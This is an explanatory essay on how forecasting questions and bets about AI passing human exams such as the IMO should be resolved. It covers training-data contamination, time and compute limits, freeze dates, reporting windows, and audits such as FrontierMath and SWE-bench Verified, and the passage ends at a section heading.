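# How to decide fairly whether an AI has passed a human exam: contamination, time limits and cheating in benchmark milestones

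## What a milestone question has to settle

A milestone question is a forecasting question, bet or prize that depends on whether an AI reaches a stated result by a stated date. Exams for people make popular milestones because outsiders already trust their grading scales. The best-known case is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for top school-age mathematicians that began in 1959. By early 2022, forecasters were estimating the probability that an AI would win gold. AI companies announced gold-level scores in July 2025, and people who had written rules years earlier then had to decide whether the announced scores met them.

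Forecasting platforms host many such questions. On Metaculus, forecasters submit probabilities that the site later scores. Any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators pick and edit the best. On a prediction market such as Manifold, users trade shares in an outcome, and the price serves as a probability. Private bettors write their own terms, often by copying existing ones. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records a wager that used the conditions of a Metaculus question, minus one clause, with a third person to settle any disagreement. Prizes have committees, such as the one advising the AIMO Prize, which offers $5 million to the first AI that enters an approved competition and performs at the standard of an IMO gold medal. The AIMO Prize's *Advisory committee announced* (2024) lists the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and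 Terence Tao among the members, who advise on both the protocols and the design of the competitions.

Resolving a question means declaring its outcome, after which people receive their money or scores. The adjudicator, who has the power to declare the outcome, applies the resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for yes, no, or no verdict. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve questions, and they treat the criteria as "akin to a legal contract". They call a question ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. Nobody gets a score in either case. On Manifold, the market's creator decides, and may cancel the market or settle it at a probability such as 75%, which Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends when conditions are only partly met.

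Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the question came true, a test that comes from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The guidelines also reject most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and an audit of an AI company's training run would take longer than that.

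Loose wording can leave a question's outcome unclear, and overly strict wording can produce the wrong outcome. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling food made from cultured animal products. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to define the terms after the fact. The paper also describes a question about a North Korean missile launch that resolved no although the launch took place, because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it. A question about AI runs the same risk whenever one of its conditions concerns something other than what the AI can do.

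### The exam

Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each country sends up to six contestants, who sit two papers on consecutive mornings. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. Contestants work alone, on paper, with only writing and drawing instruments. They may not bring books, calculators, computers or communication devices into the room. During the first half hour, they may put written questions to the Jury, the body of team leaders that also chooses the problems.

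A contestant hands in a proof, a complete argument written in the contestant's own language. Even when a problem asks for a number, the number alone is worth little. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who won gold in 1987, wrote in Rute's thread *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (2024) that he would happily give no points for a value without a proof.

Each solution earns a whole number of points from zero to seven, so a perfect total is 42. Official markers called coordinators agree each score with the contestant's team leader, using marking schemes that the Jury has approved. Once the scores are settled, the Jury normally gives medals to at most half the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so roughly one contestant in twelve gets gold. Gold therefore depends on a contestant's rank. The medal boundary, the score needed for gold, depends on how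 well that year's contestants did on that year's problems, so nobody knows it when the exam starts.

### What changes when a machine sits it

Nobody wrote those regulations with software in mind, and it takes a few more terms to say what a fair sitting would be.

Training data is the material a model learns from before anyone uses it, such as web pages, books, code and, for a mathematical system, large collections of old problems with their solutions. The training cutoff is the date after which no new material was added. A model could have learned the exam's published solutions only if its cutoff falls after the exam.

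Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on the exam, as distinct from the compute used to train it. A model can use more of it by reasoning at greater length or by making many attempts in parallel. A time limit does not cap it, because a thousand machines running for four and a half hours do 4,500 machine-hours of work in one session.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and repeated attempts. It may prompt the model to criticise its own draft and start again, or run twenty copies and choose among their answers. When a company announces that "the AI" solved a problem, it is describing the combined work of a model and a harness, both designed by people.

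A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer program can check it line by line. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and a program within it called the kernel does the final checking. Automatic checking is attractive to anyone running a contest. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* presents the company's 2025 proofs as needing no human checking.

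But the kernel checks only the proof. A person still has to judge whether the Lean statement means the same as the English problem, and this is easy to get wrong. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, which is not what any IMO problem means. *IMO Lean formalization conventions* therefore argues for giving all entrants one shared translation, because if each wrote its own, its choices could make the problem easier for its own system.

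### The IMO Grand Challenge

The first widely copied rules for a machine at the IMO came from the IMO Grand Challenge. De Moura (2019) announced the project to Lean users in *IMO Grand Challenge* on 7 September 2019. There was no prize money; when someone asked about a reward, he listed glory and seven-digit salaries. A year later, he told Quanta Magazine that Lean would probably score zero if it entered (*At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*).

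The IMO Grand Challenge set out its rules on one page and called them "only a preliminary proposal". Most of the rules address a recognisable worry.

The AI receives each problem as a formal statement in Lean and must return a formal proof. The stated purpose was to remove ambiguity about scoring. A natural-language proof needs an expert reader, and the IMO's marking schemes are not public, so an outsider could not have confirmed the marks.

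The Lean kernel must be able to check each proof within 10 minutes, about as long as a human judge spends judging a human's solution. The limit also excludes proofs so long that checking them would be a major task.

The AI gets no partial credit, because Lean's kernel can only accept or reject a proof. This avoids arguments over whether an incomplete solution deserves two points or three, but it also makes gold harder for an AI to win than for a human. The AI's total is always a multiple of seven, so with a medal boundary of B points it needs B/7 complete solutions, rounded up. If the boundary is 29, a human can win gold with four full solutions and one point on another problem, while an AI needs five full solutions because four give it only 28 points.

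The AI gets the human time limit, four and a half hours for each set of three problems, with no limit on computing power. The time limit matters because the founders expected a machine to win by search. Buzzard told Quanta Magazine that a computer might succeed by having thousands of ideas and rejecting them until it found the right one, and that kind of search improves with every extra day. The Lean-based system in ByteDance Seed (2025) earned 30 points, a silver medal, after three days on the 2025 problems. After searching for longer, it completed proofs of five of the six problems, which would be worth 35 points, a gold-medal score that year.

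The system must be open source, easy to reproduce and public before the first day of the exam. These requirements address the worries that the builders might adjust the system after seeing the problems and that outsiders might be unable to repeat the result. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records an early objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the clause could lead to a "no" even if an AI had the claimed capability.

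Lastly, the AI cannot query the internet, where solutions may appear soon after the exam and where a human helper could be waiting.

These rules depend on one another. Because the Lean kernel checks everything, a system can make a million attempts and discard the failures by itself, so the rules don't need to limit attempts. The code is public before day one, which removes the need for a separate freeze date (the date by which a system must be finished) or a deadline for announcing the result. Without Lean and open release, the rules would need all three clauses.

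Later question writers mostly dropped those conditions. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* kept the time limit, the unlimited computing power and the ban on internet access, but it accepted natural-language proofs from closed systems and so had to add a one-month reporting window. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had taken the opposite side from Yudkowsky on the forecast, eventually specified that a natural-language entrant must submit a single final proof and may not pick the best of a hundred attempts. The open-source condition survived in some questions, including Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021).

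### How the project lapsed

The Grand Challenge never held a contest. One technical obstacle was that many IMO problems require the contestant to find something, whereas a Lean theorem is a statement to prove. Problem 1 of 2023, for example, was to find all composite numbers with a certain property, and the answer is the powers of primes. If the problem is formalised carelessly, a program can answer "the numbers that have this property" and give a proof that Lean's kernel accepts, without solving the problem. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as an explicit answer. In Lacker's thread *Current status?* (2020), a Lean developer said that long discussion had produced nothing satisfactory, and participants were still complaining in August 2023 that the committee had not decided. Joseph Myers, a regular in those discussions, had suggested an "easy mode" that includes the answer in the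 statement, on condition that nobody then claims to have solved the actual IMO problem.

In January 2023, Myers also proposed four rules to keep entrants honest. Entrants should finish coding and training before the exam. The marking should be public and open to independent checking. Independent people should agree the formal statements beforehand. Entrants should also declare in advance that they are taking part, since otherwise the public hears only of the attempts that went well. The 2019 rules did not require this declaration, which seems the easiest of the four to add to any question.

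The larger reason was that the people driving the project changed their minds about what kind of system would win. Daniel Selsam, its creator, was already wavering in Rute's thread *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge* (2021). He allowed that open release might not be feasible if the winner were one organisation's billion-dollar model, and guessed that the committee would accept a win in natural language. He still insisted that nobody should over-claim before doing well on a fresh IMO. By January 2023 he was calling formal methods the underdog, because they needed a lot of human work that few people had a reason to do, while natural-language systems were improving anyway as models grew. Buzzard said that month that the committee was not active, as far as he knew, and by November 2024 he was calling the challenge "basically an inactive idea". He and de Moura had meanwhile joined the AIMO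 Prize's committee, according to AIMO Prize's *Updates*. That prize takes problems and proofs in ordinary language, a difference that Renshaw noted in *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (2023) on the day Lean users first discussed the prize.

In July 2025 the IMO's president confirmed that a Google DeepMind system had scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, and OpenAI claimed gold as well. Both used closed models that wrote proofs in natural language. In Kunvar Thaman's thread *gdm claims gold medal* (2025), one participant proposed that the committee relax its conditions. Thaman answered that nobody can waive agreed criteria afterwards, and Buzzard wrote that the intent had "absolutely" been to demand proof assistants and open source. They were right about what the criteria said, and I think anyone reading them would agree, but most people who had asked whether an AI could win IMO gold surely had their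 answer.

### What "an AI wins IMO gold" leaves open

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives "Will Waymo expand to London?" as an example of a headline too vague to resolve. Expansion could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those may come months apart. "An AI wins IMO gold" leaves even more undefined. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the July 2025 announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei, whose summary of the conditions was careful for a claim of this kind: two sessions of 4.5 hours, no tools or internet, the official problem statements, and proofs in natural language. Someone resolving a question from that summary alone would still have to find out most of the following.

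1. Did the problems, their solutions or close copies of them get into the training data, and how much could that have raised the score?
2. Which exam counts: this year's IMO, any past one, or new problems of similar difficulty? What were the training cutoff and the freeze date?
3. Does the clock cover the whole session or each problem separately? How much computing power did the system use, how many attempts did it make, and what chose the one to submit?
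4. Which tools did the harness supply, and did a person translate a problem, give a hint or restart a failed run? What happens if the model itself breaks a rule?
5. Who marked the proofs, against which scheme and which medal boundary, and what can an outsider check?
6. By what date must the result be public, who decides if the two sides read the criteria differently, and does an unclear case resolve as no, as a probability or not at all?

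## How exam answers get into training data and how far they raise scores

If a model's training cutoff is before the exam, its training data can't include the published solutions, but contamination is still possible in two ways: older problems may closely resemble the new ones, and some developers have the answers to the tests they report results on. If the cutoff is after the exam, or is unknown outside the company, there are several more ways.

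### The routes

Exam answers usually get into training data through the public web. Contestants and teachers post the problems online with full solutions, usually within a day. The organisers of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) publish neither solutions nor marking schemes, so Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, built their own marking schemes for the 2025 exam, largely from solutions on the Art of Problem Solving forum. The same solutions can enter a model's training data many times. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials, translations and scraped benchmark files among the sources.

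Developers try to filter test problems out of training data, mostly by looking for shared strings. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for shared runs of 13 words, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for shared runs of 50 characters. A translation or a reworded copy gets past both. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how many such copies survive in the training data of Olmo 3, whose makers publish that data. They counted a passage as a copy if it was worded differently from a test problem but learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. For each test problem, they retrieved the most similar passages from about 260 gigabytes of text and had a language model judge whether each was a copy. They found at least one copy for 76% of a set of problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and for every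 problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies.

The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because exercises such as flattening a nested list are common in programming tutorials. The judge model also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that researchers had labelled as different. At that rate, a hundred comparisons per problem would produce at least one false match for almost every problem. The result therefore depends on a second check, in which a stronger model reviewed the flagged pairs. The figure could also be too low, because the first judge missed some real copies and the search covered only 1% of the text from the first and largest stage of training.

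Some exam problems closely resemble ones that were online before the exam took place. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a project that runs models on new contests as soon as the problems come out. The researchers searched the web for earlier versions of the problems in two contests from February 2025: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifier for the USAMO with 30 problems across two papers, and HMMT, a harder and less famous student contest. They found similar problems online for eight of the AIME's 30 problems and one of HMMT's 30. For example, the first AIME problem requires finding the bases b in which 17 divides 97. This is the same as asking when b + 7 divides 9b + 7, and the researchers list a Quora question that asks exactly that. Most of the matches were easier problems, and the researchers judged that they made no difference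 to the overall results.

After the first stage of training, developers train a model further on worked solutions and problems with checkable answers, which they collect, pay people to write or generate with another model. Test problems can get into this data too. In one of Olmo 3's later training sets, Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because the data are public, and they can't run the same search on the training data of the closed OpenAI and Google DeepMind models behind the 2025 IMO gold claims.

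### Developers who hold the answers: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, when the previous best was about 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions apart from a planned holdout set. Under its contract, Epoch AI couldn't disclose OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that OpenAI was involved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record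 with o3*, most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu answered the criticism under a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that AI companies benefit from test sets they haven't trained on. Epoch AI was also preparing the holdout set, 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But an outsider can't check a verbal agreement, and a ban on training doesn't stop a developer from building ten versions of a model, scoring each on the benchmark and releasing the best. That would fit the model to the test without putting any of the problems in the training data. Balunovic and colleagues count this as contamination. It isn't contamination under the narrower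 definition used here, so resolution criteria that forbid only training on the problems would allow it.

Epoch AI still states that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of FrontierMath. AI developers are less likely to see an annual olympiad's problems in advance, because the organisers keep them secret until the contest starts.

### What a leak is worth

On a six-problem exam marked like the IMO, a model that fully solves three problems and earns nothing on the others scores 21 points, which would have been enough for a bronze medal at the 2025 IMO. If it can also reproduce leaked solutions to two of the problems it couldn't solve, it scores 35, enough for gold.

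That is the worst case for two leaks. If the two leaked problems are instead a random pair from the six, there is a one in five chance that the model needed help with both, three in five that it needed help with only one, and one in five that it needed help with neither, so the average gain is 7 points. Accidental near-copies probably add less, because Balunovic and colleagues and Spiesberger and colleagues both found them more often for easier problems. Solutions posted after the exam, however, cover all six problems.

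Models often can't reproduce solutions from their training data, although the example assumes they always can. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models, but at around 100 copies they rose sharply. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the text without learning mathematics from it. The models also reproduced long solutions less reliably than short ones, which suggests that a full olympiad proof is harder to memorise than a numerical answer. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and larger models gained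 more from the same number of copies, so we can infer little about a frontier model from the threshold of 100.

Adding worked solutions later in training raises scores more and takes less repetition. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers, to the training of a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after the same kind of training without those questions.

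Spiesberger and colleagues found gains even on problems with no copy in the training data. They mixed reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, into a training set at a rate of 4 items in 10,000. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. They had estimated that rate from real training data but found no copies of MuSR problems there. The experiment therefore shows what such copies would do, not what they have done to any published MuSR score. In their wider experiments, the gains mostly failed to carry over to related benchmarks. Improving on one benchmark by training on similar problems resembles a student working through past papers, as serious IMO contestants do. It wouldn't make an exam result unfair, but the result would be weaker evidence of ability outside that exam.

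*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models, using a measure that its authors had calibrated on 74 others, most of which they had deliberately contaminated by known amounts. Contamination raised scores fairly evenly and seldom changed which model came out ahead. This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but it doesn't help someone judging a gold medal, because a medal requires a fixed number of points, and the human contestants whose results determine that number get no such lift.

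### Old papers against new ones

The simplest test in use compares a model's results on an old exam and a new one. Balunovic and colleagues ran it on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, averaging each model's results over four attempts at every problem. One year's paper may be harder than the other's, so they adjusted for difficulty using human results. If contestants at a given percentile scored higher in 2024 than in 2025, they expected a model at that level to do so too. Many models beat this expectation on the 2024 paper, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, beat it by about 40. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, another maths contest, probably because fewer people copy its problems into training sets.

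How much of this could be luck? For a model with 50% accuracy on a 30-problem exam, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in a score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 points. The gap between two such exams varies more, because both scores are uncertain:

√(0.091² + 0.091²) ≈ 0.129,

or about 13 points. One model's excess of 10 to 20 points is therefore between about 0.8 and 1.5 standard errors, which happens by chance all the time. An excess of 40 points is about three, which is hard to put down to chance.

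Repeated attempts at the same problems add less information than attempts at new ones. Balunovic and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points for a model scoring near 50%, treating four attempts at 30 problems as 120 independent answers. But if a model always solves the same 15 problems and always fails the other 15, the three extra attempts add nothing. The standard error is then still 9 points, which makes the 95% interval about ±18. The case for contamination rests on the pattern across many models and on the contrast with HMMT. The pattern is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because they all took the same two exam papers and one of those papers could have suited them all unusually well.

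Contamination also explains only part of the old scores. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, just before that year's AIME, and it scored 86.7% on the new paper, slightly above the 84.4% that marked the top 1% of human contestants. By May 2026, comparing scores on old and new papers could reveal little about contamination. The MathArena team's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, so it could score at most 3 percentage points higher on an old paper.

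### Fresh problems that need proofs

Petrov and colleagues tested 11 models on the six proof problems of USAMO 2025, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. Two markers, from a team of four with national olympiad experience, graded each solution out of seven. The best total was 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, and seven of the models averaged 2 points or fewer. Of the 168 solutions from those seven models, one earned full marks.

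The team has given two different accounts of which of the 11 models came out after the exam. In the 2025 paper, it counts Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, as available before the problems became public. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the best score by a model from before the exam as just under 5%. The baseline for measuring progress on unseen proof problems is therefore about 5% or about 25%, depending on Gemini 2.5 Pro's release date.

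A year later, scores were much higher. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, GPT-5.4 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the month after the exam, so its release date doesn't rule out contamination. The Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates held in December 2025, gives a cleaner result. The MathArena team entered models that were already available, so leaked answers can't account for their scores, and the official jury marked their work. The best entry, a DeepSeek model inside a harness built for proofs, scored 86%, enough for a place among the top three humans.

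### The SWE-bench Verified audit

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows what happens when a test stays in use for years. It contains 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. For each task, a model must write a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

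Engineers audited 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Most of the flaws were tests that required details missing from the task description. A model with no inside knowledge that failed all the flawed tasks and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

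Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software being fixed, had added this parameter around version 4.1. That fact appears in Django's public release notes, which no filter for benchmark problems would remove from training data. OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for signs of memorisation. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or specific details of the task text word for word.

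OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points the leaked fixes added. The flawed tests also lowered scores, so nobody can correct a published score by subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro. Scores on that benchmark's public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited the benchmark too.

### How to detect contamination

Outsiders can compare a model's scores on old and new exams even if the model is closed, because they need only the two scores. The comparison misses contamination when the new exam has leaked too, or when the model is good enough to score near 100% on both. Even if a closed model is tested within hours or days of the new exam, the company could in theory update it before the test, though Balunovic and colleagues point out that training takes much longer. The comparison also wrongly suggests contamination whenever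 something else lowers the score on the new exam.

Another method is to alter the old problems or write new ones like them. In an early example, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a test written to match GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on the new set. Balunovic and colleagues cite the result as evidence that GSM8K was contaminated, but they also note that altered problems often require the same reasoning as the originals. A model trained on many variants of a problem can therefore pass. The method can also make a clean model look contaminated, because a small change to an olympiad problem may make it much harder or even impossible, and human results on the altered version rarely exist.

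Problems made by a generator avoid the first weakness but can differ from the exam questions they replace. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined why models from the Qwen2.5 family improved on well-known mathematics benchmarks even when their training rewarded random or wrong answers, an effect seldom seen in other models. The paper traced the effect to contamination and checked this by generating arithmetic problems that no model could have trained on. But a long calculation is a different task from a competition problem, so the check can expose suspicious results but can't show what an uncontaminated Qwen2.5 would have scored.

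A third approach is to give the model part of a problem and see whether it can supply the rest. In OpenAI's audit, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the details of one task and its fix from the task's identification number alone, which is about the clearest evidence this method can produce. Failure to complete the text proves little, since a model can remember the idea of a solution without its wording. Success can also mislead, because standard phrases and proofs are easy to guess. The prober can also reveal the answer, which was a real danger in OpenAI's audit because the prober, GPT-5, had been given the correct fix. OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints.

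Where the training data are public, people can search them directly. Exact matching is quick but misses reworded text. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that tolerates small differences in wording, and reports a manual check of 36 test items that only this looser search flagged. Looser searches also return passages that merely share a subject with a test item. To test whether such passages matter, Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on the passages closest to test problems, excluding copies, and its benchmark scores didn't improve.

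Statistical detectors look for signs that a model has seen a text before, such as unusually high confidence in its wording. Wang and colleagues tested ten of them on deliberately contaminated models. Some worked on ordinary language models, but most fell towards chance accuracy on reasoning models, the kind now tested on olympiads. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method works reliably across the different kinds of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the exam, and many question writers avoid the problem by counting only the latest exam.

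### Other reasons for a drop on a new exam

Suppose a model scores 80% on last year's paper and 60% on this year's. The new paper may have been harder. That explanation fits if human contestants' scores fell by a similar amount, which is why the adjustment for human scores in the AIME comparison matters. The adjustment is imperfect because a problem that is hard for humans may be easy for a model, and vice versa.

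Chance is a good explanation for a drop in one model's score between two short exams, but becomes a poor one if the drop recurs over several years of exam papers.

Switching from short answers to proofs can lower a model's score far more than a leak raises it. o3-mini scored 86.7% on AIME 2025 but averaged only 0.9 points out of 42 on USAMO 2025 about a month later. Both exams were new to the model, so contamination explains none of the difference. The USAMO is harder, and its markers grade the whole argument. Training for short answers also affected the proofs. On one problem, another model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the conditions, then gave the single number 2 as its final answer.

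If different people measured the two scores, the gap between them may come from the software. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation tool accepted only about 70% of the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions until developers fixed it in August 2025. A bug like that can create a 30-point gap between two equally good results. Differences in the harness or in test-time compute can also create a gap, so the old and new exams need to be run in the same way before anyone draws strong conclusions from the scores.

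Contamination is the best explanation for a drop in score from old problems to new ones when the model, format, marking and set-up are the same, human results don't predict the drop, and it is too large to be chance. The case is stronger if the model can recite the old problems, or if the gap shrinks on a contest that few people copy. QwQ-32B-Preview's 40-point excess on AIME 2024 meets most of these conditions. Many other models showed an excess of 10 to 20 points, which suggests contamination across the group but isn't enough to reject a claim about any one model.

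## Which exam counts and what the model may have seen

Outsiders usually can't find out what a closed model has trained on, so question writers try to choose an exam that the model is unlikely to have seen. In March 2021, for example, Metaculus opened a question about an open-source AI winning IMO gold, which requires the AI to sit the most recent IMO at the time.

An adjudicator can apply this clause just by checking dates. If old papers counted, someone would have to show that none of the solutions were in the training data. A developer could also try its model on all of the sixty-odd past papers and announce the best result. Paul Christiano's disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky over IMO gold became a Manifold market. In the market's description, Christiano wrote that a version allowing any past IMO at any time would get a "much much higher probability".

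The clause still allows a developer to train a model on the solutions before giving it the exam. The IMO takes place every July, so each exam stays the most current one for about a year, but solutions appear online within a day. A developer could train a model on the July solutions in October, give it the exam in January and still satisfy the clause.

The Metaculus user qumeric (2022) asked in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* about the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* tied its outcome to that question and specified that the contest had to be the most current IOI and that the AI should not use any data uploaded after it. Metaculus dated the achievement to 3 February 2025, about five months after the 2024 contest, and the Manifold market then resolved yes.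 The trader who raised the result on Manifold cited a paper reporting o3's gold on the 2024 problems, but did not mention what o3 had trained on.

OpenAI's 2024 result was only at the 49th percentile, according to The Decoder (2025). At the 2025 contest, an OpenAI system earned a gold-level score on new problems and reached the 98th percentile. The February resolution was therefore early by months at most, but anyone who accepted it at the time was trusting OpenAI about the training data.

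### Three ways to date a model

Question writers can guard against the model having seen the exam by setting date limits for the model as well as the exam. They can require that the developer finished the system before the exam, that all the training data predates it, or that the result became public soon afterwards.

Christiano's bet required the system to be finished by the time of the exam. The developer had to have written the software, the computers had to exist, and someone had to have selected the software and parameters for the attempt, so nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems. Such a system can't contain solutions posted after the exam, which leaves only advance leaks and older near-copies of the problems as sources of contamination. But the rule wrongly excludes a model finished in August using data from the spring, even though it contains no more information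 about the July problems than a model finished in June.

Outsiders can check when a system was finished only if they can get a copy from before the exam. The IMO Grand Challenge's open-release rule guaranteed such a copy, but it excluded both of the closed systems behind the 2025 gold claims. A company that wants to keep its model private could instead publish a hash before the exam. A hash is a short string computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. An auditor could later use it to confirm that the files existed before the exam, but would have to rerun the exam to confirm that they produced the answers.

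The freeze date has to cover the harness as well as the model. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) mentions a UCLA professor who claimed a gold-level result on the 2025 problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a harness but no additional training. Google had released the model before the exam, but the professor hadn't registered the attempt in advance, so nobody could tell whether seeing the problems had influenced the harness.

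A rule about the training cutoff is more lenient, since it admits the model finished in August, but it depends almost entirely on the developer's word. In spring 2025 a trader on Manifold, pietrokc, pointed out that companies build models in many stages, so a model has no clear date of manufacture. He thought a company could release a model in October with a stated cutoff in May that had still seen the July problems. He also doubted that filtering would catch every copy. As with FrontierMath, a developer can follow the rule and still choose the version of its model that scores best on the exam. The rule can also be too strict, because it excludes a model whose later data had nothing to do with mathematics, such as a month of news articles.

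Anyone can check whether a result met a reporting deadline, because announcements are dated. Manifold's market on the 2025 IMO required reliable publications to report the result by 20 August, within a month of the contest. Its creator wanted to give developers enough time to finalise and publish results while minimising the chance that solutions would accidentally enter the training data. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) dates OpenAI's announcement to 19 July, three days after the second exam paper. Google DeepMind's result was public by 21 July, so both met the deadline with a month to spare.

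A one-month window protects better against accidental contamination than against cheating. Training a large model from scratch takes longer than a month, but a developer could train a finished model on a few worked solutions in a day or so. The market therefore also banned access to the problems before the test, but an outsider can't verify that a developer complied. The window also wrongly excludes results that take a long time to mark or that a company keeps quiet. One trader in the Manifold discussion of Christiano's bet thought a company might keep an IMO gold secret if people saw it as a close precursor to much more powerful AI.

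The same system can pass under one rule and fail under another. Suppose contestants sit the exam on 15 and 16 July and the reporting window closes on 20 August.

| System | Latest exam? | Finished before the exam? | Earlier data only? | Reported in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished in June, result public on 19 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finished in June, tested in July, result public in December | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
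| Data end in May, finished and tested in October | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Trained on posted solutions in late July, result public on 10 August | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only the system in the last row has seen the answers, yet it passes both of the date-based tests that an outsider can apply. Christiano therefore used the announcement date as evidence of when the system was finished. If the attempt came less than a week after the IMO and nothing clearly indicated that the company had adjusted its system after a failure, he would give it the benefit of the doubt. After a longer delay he would become more suspicious, because a company with a finished system has no real reason to wait.

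Exam organisers can make the window much shorter, since they decide when entrants get the problems. At the 2026 IMO, technology companies received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam, and had to submit solutions to the organisers within a set time, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence went further in the rules for its separate AI track (IOAI, 2026). Companies had to register by 15 July. They would receive three tasks under embargo at the start of each student round, on 4 and 6 August, and each model's work would be due within six hours. Companies could keep training their models until 4 August without gaining an improper advantage, because they wouldn't have the tasks yet. Awards were open only to open-weight and publicly accessible models, whose results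 the jury could reproduce. Private models would get a rank but no award, so the organisers could include them without vouching for their results.

### Could o3 win the bet on the 2024 paper?

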